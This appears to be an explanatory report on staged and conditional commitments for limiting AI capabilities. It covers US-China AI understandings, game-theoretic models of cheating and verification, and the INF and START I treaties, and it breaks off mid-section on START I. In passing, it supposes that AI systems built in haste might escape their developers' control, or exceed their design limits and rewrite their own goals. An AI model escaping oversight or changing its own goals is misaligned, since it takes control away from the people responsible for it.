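# Phased and Conditional Commitments in International Agreements on AI Capabilities

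## What are phased and conditional commitments, and what have states agreed on AI so far?

A phased commitment is one that a state carries out in stages set in advance. A conditional commitment binds a state only if a stated condition holds, such as another state's compliance. Governments that distrust each other have long used both in arms agreements. A state that gives up a little at a time, or only for as long as its rival does the same, has less to lose if the rival cheats.

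Researchers have proposed commitments of this kind to limit how capable AI systems become. In 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies called for a slowdown that would need China's cooperation. Most discussion concerns the United States and China, which have the most advanced systems. As of early December 2026, the two countries have no binding limit on AI capabilities, but they have a promise about nuclear weapons, a plan for talks and a channel for reporting incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

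### The basic terms

A party is a state that is bound by an agreement or is negotiating one. A restraint is anything a party gives up under the agreement, such as a weapon or the right to build a larger AI system.

A phased commitment is carried out in stages, like a loan repaid in monthly instalments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned chemical weapons and took effect in 1997, gave countries that owned such weapons three years to destroy the first 1% of the most dangerous category, five years to reach 20%, seven to reach 45% and ten to finish. Each country had to meet these deadlines even if the others were late, so the commitment was phased but not conditional.

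A conditional commitment depends on a stated condition, as when a house buyer makes an offer subject to a survey. France, Britain and the Soviet Union made such commitments when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Each added a reservation that it would no longer be bound toward any enemy that broke the ban first. The whole ban applied from the first day, so these commitments were conditional but not phased.

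A commitment's trigger is the event or measurement that switches it on or off. Under those reservations, the trigger was an enemy's gas attack, which an army would almost certainly notice. For AI, the trigger could be a capability. For instance, two countries could agree to stop building larger systems once either has a system that can design a dangerous virus without human help.

A reciprocal step is a restraint that one party adopts and expects the other to match before any further restraints follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from its ships, and he invited Moscow to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable Soviet cuts eight days later, although no treaty obliged either leader to act.

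Agreements often mix these forms. The parties to an AI agreement could first exchange information, then admit inspectors, and finally accept a limit, with each party required to begin a new stage only if the other has completed the previous one.

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a program until it performs well on enormous amounts of data. Engineers call the computing power this takes compute, and count it in operations (FLOP). A capability is something a model can do, such as writing software or finding holes in a network's defences, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The distinction between compute and capability matters for any agreement because compute comes from chips in buildings, while a capability may stay unknown, even to the model's developer, until somebody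 tests for it.

### Why a state can want restraint and still fear going first

Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose once between restraining their AI development and racing ahead, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each party, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

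If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Trusting B does not change A's choice, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is one more whatever *p* is. A's choice will change only if a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint changes the payoffs, or if the parties face the same choice again, so that B can respond later to what A does now.

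Now suppose both parties believe that a race is dangerous even for the winner, because a system built in haste might escape its developers' control. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint, so both 4s in the table become 2s and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does best by showing restraint if it expects B to do so (3 against 2), but still does best by racing if it expects B to race (1 against 0).

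This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, though any of them may run off after a hare. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both parties restrain and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so A should restrain if *p* is greater than one half.

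That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to stop alone. If A thinks stopping alone would leave it at the mercy of a hostile power, and values that outcome at −3 instead of 0, restraint is worth 6*p* − 3 and A needs to be more than 80% sure that B will stop too. A government can therefore sincerely prefer that everyone stop, think its rival probably would, and still keep going.

Even in a stag hunt, A learns little from B's promise to restrain, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. B would make that promise whatever it planned to do, because it is better off when A restrains. A's restraint raises B's payoff from 0 to 3 if B restrains, and from 1 to 2 if B races. A therefore needs evidence that B could not easily fake.

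The parties may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of a stag hunt and B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too once it realises this. Mutual restraint therefore fails if even one party believes it can win safely.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have reached three understandings about AI.

| | Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Humans in major military decisions (November 2026) |
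| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it written? | Yes, in each government's account of the meeting | Yes, in separate American and Chinese texts | No |
| Does it have stages or conditions? | No | A date for one meeting, no conditions | None announced |
| Does it limit an AI capability? | No, only one use of AI | No | No, only some uses of AI |
| Can the other side check it? | No agreed means | Only whether officials attend and answer | No announced means |

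At a meeting in 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. This required nothing new of the United States, because the Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop". The promise also leaves each country free to build any AI system it likes, including one that advises the person who decides.

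The September 2026 arrangement is the most detailed of the three. American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Each government published its own text when the visit ended. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which nearly match. Both provide for a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents.

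The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text still uses "AI".

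Neither text defines an incident, which is the larger gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An incident is the closest thing the arrangement has to a trigger, because it should prompt a notification. Without a definition, each government decides for itself whether an incident has occurred, and neither can accuse the other of failing to report one. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed that the two sides fix this by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and settling which ones they must report. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in early December in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

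US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue. On 10 November he said that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the payoff table, this would help in a stag hunt, because better information can raise each party's confidence in the other, but it would not help if one party would race anyway.

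Even this modest programme may be behind schedule. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting there.

Trump and Xi did reach the third understanding in Shenzhen, if Bessent's account is right. On 20 November he told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but his wording leaves the scope open. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later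 that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version covers an automated strike by a single drone, but the other two quite possibly do not.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention military operations. Bessent's account is compatible with Xinhua's, but only his describes a commitment. The presidents may have merely voiced a shared attitude that Bessent made sound firmer. Centrum.cz raised that doubt and asked whether approving a whole operation would count as enough human involvement or whether a commander must confirm every strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed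 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The understanding is therefore wider than the 2024 one, covering far more than nuclear weapons, but it is also much looser. Compliance would be hard to monitor even under a carefully worded agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but another state may be unable to tell a strike that an officer approved from one that a machine launched alone.

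The two armed forces are also working on a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, which their governments agreed in September to sign, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It is not an AI agreement, though it would presumably apply to a crisis set off by an automated weapon. The two sides had not finished it by early December, and differing views within the US administration had slowed the work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The leaders' next chance to add anything is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, as the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

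### What the two governments have said about slowing down

None of these understandings calls for either country to slow AI development, and both governments have responded coolly to people who propose doing so. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown. He wrote that it would require cooperation with China, and he also called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to that country. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call to slow down.

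Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). On 19 November, a few hours before he met Xi, he told leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management.

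Beijing's reply was less direct. Asked about the three executives' appeal, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). Asked again a day later, he said that China puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, as Xinhua reported in *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

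News outlets, including Semafor (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*), read this as a refusal. China has offered no slowdown, so the reading is fair as a description of policy. But Guo attacked the motives behind the appeal and never said whether China would slow down if the United States did. The chip limits in Amodei's essay gave Beijing an easy reason for suspicion. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summarized China's question in the Los Angeles Times: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

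Taken literally, "whoever wins AI, wins" describes the first payoff table, in which a state's best outcome is to race alone. Xi's and Guo's remarks about human control fit the stag hunt better, because they imply that some outcomes of a race would be bad for everyone. Neither the slogan nor the remarks are strong evidence of what the governments believe. Leaders who expect to bargain have reason to look unwilling to make a deal and, based on the last section of arithmetic above, leaders have reason to sound worried about safety whether or not they are.

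Chinese advisers have spoken more plainly than the ministry. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. According to The Free Press Journal, he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he said restrictions should target. Amodei's most recent essay makes a related proposal, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

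Gao and Amodei do not speak for their governments, and Trump's objection to "anything to control" AI would cover the narrow proposal as well as the broad one. Still, Gao's exception has the form of a conditional commitment, with a dangerous capability as the trigger. A government that refuses to slow down today could agree to keep developing until a defined event occurs and then stop, provided that its rival also stops. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered such a commitment.

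## Why would dividing an agreement into steps make states keep it?

No court can make Washington or Beijing keep a promise about AI, so each government would keep one only while it expected to do better by complying than by cheating. Dividing an agreement into steps can make complying the better choice, because a party that cheats on an early step gains little and loses the benefits of all the later steps.

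### Many small bargains instead of one

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other has a reason to keep its money, and since both can foresee this, neither pays. If they instead pay in a thousand instalments of $1,000, each can test the other's good faith without ever having more than $1,000 at risk.

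Small bargains are also useful practice. Schelling suggested that parties facing a major negotiation should look for minor matters to settle first, so that each can show it understands the long-term value of good faith. A record of past deals also keeps whoever proposes the next one from looking overeager, which matters to leaders who want to seem reluctant.

Dividing an agreement into steps can also help cheats. If the only punishment is drastic, a party can commit a series of small violations, none serious enough to provoke it. Schelling's remedy was to make the punishments small too. For example, an aid donor's threat to cut payments slightly after each misuse of funds is easier to believe than a threat to end all aid.

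How much it helps to divide an agreement into steps depends on whether states can reverse the steps they take. Not training a large AI model is an ongoing commitment that a state can abandon at any time, whereas a state cannot undo destroying a missile or revealing a secret.

### Restraint that a party can drop at any time

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table, game theorists call the payoff of 3 for mutual restraint *R* (reward), the 1 for mutual racing *P* (punishment) and the 4 for racing alone *T* (temptation). Suppose the parties now face the same choice every period, and each restrains until the other races, then races forever. This rule is harsh, since one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

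The discount factor, *δ*, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period against this one. A party that always complies gets *R* now, *δR* next period, *δ*²*R* after that and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). A party that cheats gets *T* now and *P* in every later period, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Complying is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

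With the payoffs in the table, complying is worth at least as much as cheating if the discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating 13. At 0.2, complying is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so both parties race.

This assumes that each party discovers cheating after one period. If discovery takes *k* periods, the cheat collects 4 in each, and the requirement becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The political scientist James Fearon derived the same relation for continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). If a period is a month, the required discount factor is 0.33 for a detection lag of one month, 0.76 for four months and 0.91 for a year.

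In this model, dividing the restraint into steps over time helps, as long as each party can check the other after every step. A party with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 would break a pledge that its rival could check only once a year, because its yearly discount factor is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, which is below the required one third. It would keep the same pledge if its rival could check every month. Making the restraint smaller does not help, because halving every payoff in the table leaves the required discount factor at one third.

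Laboratory evidence supports the general idea. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some ending at random and others after a fixed number of rounds. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and its effect was close to what theory predicts. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that players cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by abandoning it alone.

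Even very patient parties may fail to cooperate, though, because permanent racing is also an equilibrium, as Frechette and Yuksel (2016) point out. In the stag hunt, where racing alone yields only 2, the condition holds for any discount factor. The only obstacle there is what the parties expect of each other, so Schelling's practice bargains would help most.

### Restraint that a party cannot take back

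Suppose two countries each own 100 missiles. Destroying one missile makes its owner worse off by *c* = 1 and the other country better off by *b* = 2, so each would gain 100 if both destroyed all their missiles. But if they must do so on the same day, each does better by keeping its own. It avoids a loss of 100, and its rival has no later step to withhold and cannot threaten to rebuild.

All that a party can withhold is its next step. Let the current step be *s* missiles and each later step *r* times the one before. Complying now costs *cs*. The other side's missiles for this step are worth *bs* whether or not the party complies, because both act at once, so they do not affect the choice. What the party stands to lose is its net gain on all later steps:

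(*b* − *c*)*s* × (*δr* + *δ*²*r*² + …) = (*b* − *c*)*s* × *δr*/(1 − *δr*).

Both parties comply if this is at least *cs*, which simplifies to *r* ≥ *c*/(*bδ*). The steps can therefore shrink, but only slowly enough that what remains is always worth at least as much as a party could save by cheating now. They must shrink, because the missiles would otherwise run out, so *r* must be below 1. Since the steps add up to *s*/(1 − *r*), the first step can be at most 1 − *r* of the total.

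| With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest safe size of each step, relative to the last | 56% | 83% |
| Largest safe first step | 44% of the total | 17% of the total |
| Total after three steps | 83% | 42% |
| Total after five steps | 95% | 60% |
| Steps needed to reach 90% | 4 | 13 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a country that cheats on the first step saves 44 missiles and loses later gains worth 44, so it has just enough reason to comply. If the discount factor is 0.5 or less, *r* would have to be at least 1, and the parties cannot safely exchange even one missile.

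Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, proved that two identical parties cannot sustain any faster schedule in which they take equal steps. They assumed that the parties move at the same time, see everything the other has done and can never reduce their restraint. If the parties take turns instead, they can do almost as well, provided they are patient. Lockwood and Thomas mentioned disarmament as an application because complex weapons are hard to rebuild.

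Assuming constant costs and benefits is optimistic, since a country probably values its last ten missiles more than its first ten. Lockwood and Thomas found that when payoffs change smoothly, the parties stop short of the level that would be best for both. In one of their examples, the cost of each further unit rises until it equals the benefit at that level. Two parties with a discount factor of 0.8 then get 80% of the way there. Near that level, another step brings each side almost no net gain, but a party still saves a lot by skipping its own step.

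The secrets two rivals could exchange also depend partly on how much revealing a secret hurts its owner compared with how much it helps the other side. Revealing a method that stops a model from helping terrorists might hurt its owner little and help the other side a lot, so the parties could share such methods in large steps. Revealing a trick for making models more capable might hurt its owner nearly as much as it helps the rival. The steps would then have to be tiny, and if the owner's loss exceeded the rival's gain, the two sides would have no bargain to make.

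Lockwood and Thomas also found that slightly reversible restraint supports more cooperation than fully irreversible restraint. Reversibility lets a state that cheats gain a little more, but it also lets the victim punish the cheat by withdrawing some of its own restraint, and the second effect is stronger. Two countries might therefore cooperate more by switching off data centres than by scrapping them, even though scrapping looks like the firmer commitment.

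### The trouble with a last step

The schedules in the table never quite finish, but governments usually want an agreement with a final stage. Suppose the two countries plan ten steps of ten missiles each. Each country would lose 10 by taking the tenth step, and nothing follows it, so neither takes it. Both can foresee this at the ninth step, so they have no reason to take that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither country takes even the first. Schelling's Red Cross payments have the same weakness, since nothing follows the thousandth instalment.

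An agreement can avoid this unravelling if no step is known to be the last. Frechette and Yuksel note that, in theory, a chance of the game ending is equivalent to discounting. If there is always an 80% chance of another step, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore acts as though its discount factor were 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). With the missile payoffs, that factor still allows a first step of 31%.

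The parties can also offer a reward for completing all the steps. Suppose that countries which complete all ten enter a trade arrangement one period later, worth 12 to each, and that any country that cheats is excluded. At a discount factor of 0.9, the arrangement is worth 10.8 at the final step, slightly more than the 10 a country gives up by taking that step. Both countries therefore take the last step, and they have even more reason to take the earlier ones.

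Some kinds of cooperation by themselves give states a continuing reason to keep an agreement. Chisik (1998) modelled trade deals in which countries specialise and invest for each other's markets. They cannot recover those investments, so breaking the deal becomes more costly every year and tariffs can keep falling. Arms agreements probably provide less of this incentive, so negotiators would have to add it deliberately.

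Fearon gave the unravelling argument little weight, because the result depends on both sides knowing the final date and each knowing that the other knows it. Experiments suggest that cooperation does unravel, but only partly. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players of fixed-length games learn to cooperate up to some round and then stop, and that the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience. Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection began earlier in the games over the first several days but stabilised after about a week, because roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating anyway. Governments employ people to think about the last step, so I would not count on them to keep cooperating as those players did.

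### When each side doubts the other's motives

So far, each party has known the other's payoffs, but in practice A may not know whether B wants lasting restraint or is waiting for a good moment to cheat. Watson (1999) modelled this problem in *Starting small and renegotiation*. According to the summary in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson 2022), each partner in the model is either a good type, who could cooperate indefinitely if both sides' motives were known, or a bad type, who will eventually betray the other. The stakes can change over time, and all payoffs grow in proportion to them. Under these conditions, good types can always build lasting cooperation if they start small, however pessimistic they are at first.

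Suppose state A gains 1 per period from full cooperation with state B and has a discount factor of 0.9. Full cooperation is then worth 10 in total to A if B is a good partner. A bad partner would gain 20 by betraying A at full stakes, and A would lose 15. If A can only choose between full stakes and nothing, it must be at least 60% sure that B is good before it cooperates. If A starts with a tenth of the stakes, it loses only 1.5 from an immediate betrayal.

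A cannot then raise the stakes quickly, because a bad partner would behave well until they were high. Let the stakes be *x* now and *y* next period. A bad partner with the same discount factor gets 20*x* by betraying A now, and *x* + 18*y* by cooperating once and betraying A next period. It will betray A now only if *y* is at most 19/18 of *x*, so the stakes can rise by only about 5.6% per period. At that rate, going from a tenth of full stakes to full stakes takes 43 periods. If bad partners betray A at the start, A now needs to be only 44% sure of B. In Hua and Watson's own model, bad partners drop out gradually, and cooperation can begin with even less confidence.

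Early success puts this slow schedule at risk, because once the first few steps have gone well, A becomes confident and wants to jump to full stakes. But a bad B that expects this will behave well for those few steps and then cheat. Hua and Watson therefore looked for schedules that A would never want to change partway through. A treaty that leaders cannot easily speed up after a good first year has a similar advantage.

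In Watson's model, the steps start small because the parties need to learn about each other, and then they grow. Lockwood and Thomas's steps shrink over time, because the parties need to keep something in reserve. Rivals who distrust each other and are giving something up irreversibly have both problems, so they would probably need small steps at the beginning and the end, with larger ones between.

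A first step can also be too small. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of volunteers play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs had the same proportions as the first table. The pairs earned most when about a third of the stakes were in the first round. When the first round held much less than that, even a player who meant to cheat in the second lost little by cooperating in the first, so cooperation revealed little about a player's intentions. Players who could propose the split moved toward one third and earned more than players whose split a computer had chosen. By this logic, sending officials to the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing promised in September would reveal little about either government's willingness to accept limits, because even an unwilling government would lose almost nothing by attending.

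### Patient parties bargain harder

In all of these models, parties that value the future can enforce more agreements. Fearon agreed, but argued that such parties may also take longer to reach one. An agreement can usually take several forms, and the parties disagree about which is best. The more a state cares about the future, the more it gains from better terms and the less it minds waiting for them.

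In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out until one gives in. Both lose by waiting because they have no agreement in the meantime. In his numerical example, leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the average wait in that equilibrium would be two years.

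The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. When parties know each other's payoffs and can propose any compromise, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. But long standoffs can still occur when each side hides the least it would accept, because holding out is then a way to show toughness. Governments do hide the least they would accept, so Fearon's objection probably applies to AI.

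Leaving out a known last step prevents a staged agreement from unravelling, but it also makes the agreement last longer, which gives the parties more reason to bargain hard over its terms. A short, modest first stage should be easier to settle, unless the parties think it will set the pattern for later stages.

Fearon's model also implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect to be unable to enforce any deal, though they may sign vague agreements for political purposes. The American and Chinese understandings on AI fit this pattern, since the two sides have not agreed on a way to check them. But the understandings are also consistent with two governments having only just begun to talk.

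### When a short lead could be decisive

Every calculation above assumes that the victim of cheating can respond later. With AI, a party may fear that a lead of a few months would let its rival build systems that the party could never catch up with or defend against. If that happened, the party would have no later chance to punish the cheating.

Suppose both parties have a discount factor of 0.95 per half-year, but each half-year one of them might gain a decisive lead, which would end the exchange. If the chance of that is 10%, the effective discount factor is about 0.86, and the missile payoffs allow a first step of 42%. If the chance is 45%, the effective factor is 0.52 and the first step can be only 4%. At 50%, the parties cannot safely take any irreversible step.

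Expectations alone can prevent cooperation. The political scientist Tingley quotes an account in which European states failed to cooperate because many people expected that war or a shift in power would soon decide who controlled the continent. Tingley adds that a state may rationally start a conflict now if its rival will be stronger later. A leading party that expects to lose its lead in AI could reason the same way.

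Cheating is even more tempting if it could produce the decisive lead. In the earlier repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 and ordinary cheating 13. If a decisive lead is worth 100, a party gains by cheating if it thinks a single secret effort has more than a 21% chance of achieving that lead.

Dividing an agreement into steps protects the parties only if each step limits what a cheat could achieve before the other side noticed and responded. Smaller steps do not necessarily do this. A country that secretly keeps one missile gains only that missile, but a country that secretly trains a powerful model may gain the same advantage whether it does so in the first stage of an agreement or the fifth, and it keeps the model after its rival finds out.

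The value a government places on winning matters as much as its chance of winning. A government that sees the race as a stag hunt might value a decisive lead at less than 29 instead of 100, and cheating would then be a mistake even if it were certain to produce the lead.

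## What happened in earlier agreements that were carried out in stages?

Between 1987 and 2015, the United States made four agreements with hostile governments, each limiting weapons or nuclear programmes in stages. Two took thousands of missiles and warheads out of service on schedule. The other two held back nuclear programmes in North Korea and Iran for several years and then broke down. The staging explains part of this difference, but so do domestic politics, secret cheating and how much each party wanted to keep what it was giving up.

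| | INF Treaty (1987) | START I (1991) | North Korea (1994) | Iran (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Order of steps** | Inventory, then destruction over three years | Three falling ceilings over seven years | Freeze, fuel oil, reactor building, full inspection, dismantling | Nuclear cuts, sanctions relief, gradual expiry of limits |
| **Who moved first** | Soviet Union, by seven weeks | Both, to the same deadlines | North Korea | Iran |
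| **What a party could reverse** | Little, though it kept the warheads | Little, though it kept the warheads | The freeze, within months | Sanctions relief quickly, most nuclear cuts more slowly |
| **Check before the next step** | Not required, but inspectors watched the destruction | Not required, but inspections ran throughout | Full inspection due before key reactor parts arrived | International inspectors had to confirm the cuts before relief |
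| **How it ended** | US withdrawal in 2019 | Cuts complete in 2001, expiry in 2009 | Collapse in 2002–03 | US withdrawal in 2018, UN sanctions back in 2025 |

### The INF Treaty: unequal cuts to the same limit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the US inspection agency's chronology, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts.

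The two sides accepted these unequal cuts because they led to equal limits. The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) required both to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months. It limited each side to longer-range missiles carrying no more than 200 warheads in total after 29 months, and to none after three years. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and the American missiles carried one each, so the 29-month ceiling allowed 66 SS-20s or 200 American missiles.

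| Missiles destroyed by the end of | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 (May 1989) | 945 (51%) | 324 (38%) |
| Year 2 (May 1990) | 1,646 (89%) | 495 (59%) |
| Year 3 (May 1991) | 1,846 (100%) | 846 (100%) |

The Soviets destroyed their first missile on 22 July 1988 and the Americans destroyed theirs on 8 September. The inspection agency's official history, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the quick Soviet start to the larger number of Soviet missiles and to the 18-month deadline, which covered more than 900 of them.

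Each side first checked the other's inventory. By the end of August 1988, the Americans had carried out 133 of these baseline inspections and the Soviets 31. Inspectors also watched the missiles being burned, crushed or blown up, and each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites. Each also stationed inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. But neither had to wait for the other to pass a check before destroying its own missiles, and the Soviets began doing so before the baseline inspections were over.

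Under the models in the previous section, the third year should have been the most dangerous, because the Americans had 351 missiles left to destroy, the Soviets had only 200, and no more cuts would follow. Both sides finished anyway, probably because each was giving up less than the totals suggest. They could remove the warheads and guidance systems before destroying a missile, and they still had thousands of long-range weapons.

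The United States also had little wish to keep its missiles. NATO had decided to deploy them in response to the SS-20, and from 1981 President Reagan offered to give them up if Moscow scrapped its own, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. This situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, so Washington mainly needed assurance that Moscow was scrapping its missiles, which the inspectors could provide.

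The United States had proposed phased cuts in February 1986, but the schedule alone did not produce an agreement. The breakthrough came a year later, when Gorbachev agreed to settle these missiles separately from other arms. West Germany removed another obstacle with a conditional commitment. Chancellor Kohl promised to dismantle his country's 72 shorter-range missiles if the two superpowers scrapped all of theirs, so the United States did not have to negotiate over an ally's weapons.

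Russia's alleged violation of the INF Treaty came long after the treaty's last stage. Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). By the American account, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes the U.S. claim that Russia first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher and, by combining the two kinds of tests, was able to develop a mobile missile with a banned range, according to the same account.

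In 2013 the United States told Russia it was concerned that a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

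Longer inspections might not have exposed the missile, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and the Soviet factory they monitored assembled ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. Once the Americans had evidence, they had no later step to withhold. They could protest, develop weapons of their own or leave, and leaving would free Russia to deploy the missile openly. Russia's conduct may not have been the only reason they left, since President Trump also complained that the treaty did not bind China, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) noted.

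### START I and New START: falling ceilings

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads they carried. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* contains three sets of ceilings, which are the same for both sides.

| Months after entry into force | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
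| 60 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 84 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Both sides started with a little over 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so the last phase required the largest cut. A schedule designed to deter cheating would have started with large cuts and ended with small ones. The weapon that most worried Washington was the ten-warhead SS-18, and the Soviets also promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 of its launchers every year for seven years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991).

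Five months after START I was signed, the Soviet Union dissolved and left its strategic weapons in four new states. All four joined the treaty, but it did not take effect until December 1994 (Arms Control Association, *START I at a Glance*). The United States and Russia still completed their reductions by the deadline of 5 December 2001. *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* (Bleek) put the total cut at more than 40% and over 4,000 warheads. According to the Acronym Institute (2002), Russia said on the deadline day that it had questions about how some obligations had been carried out, but it had not let them delay its own cuts.

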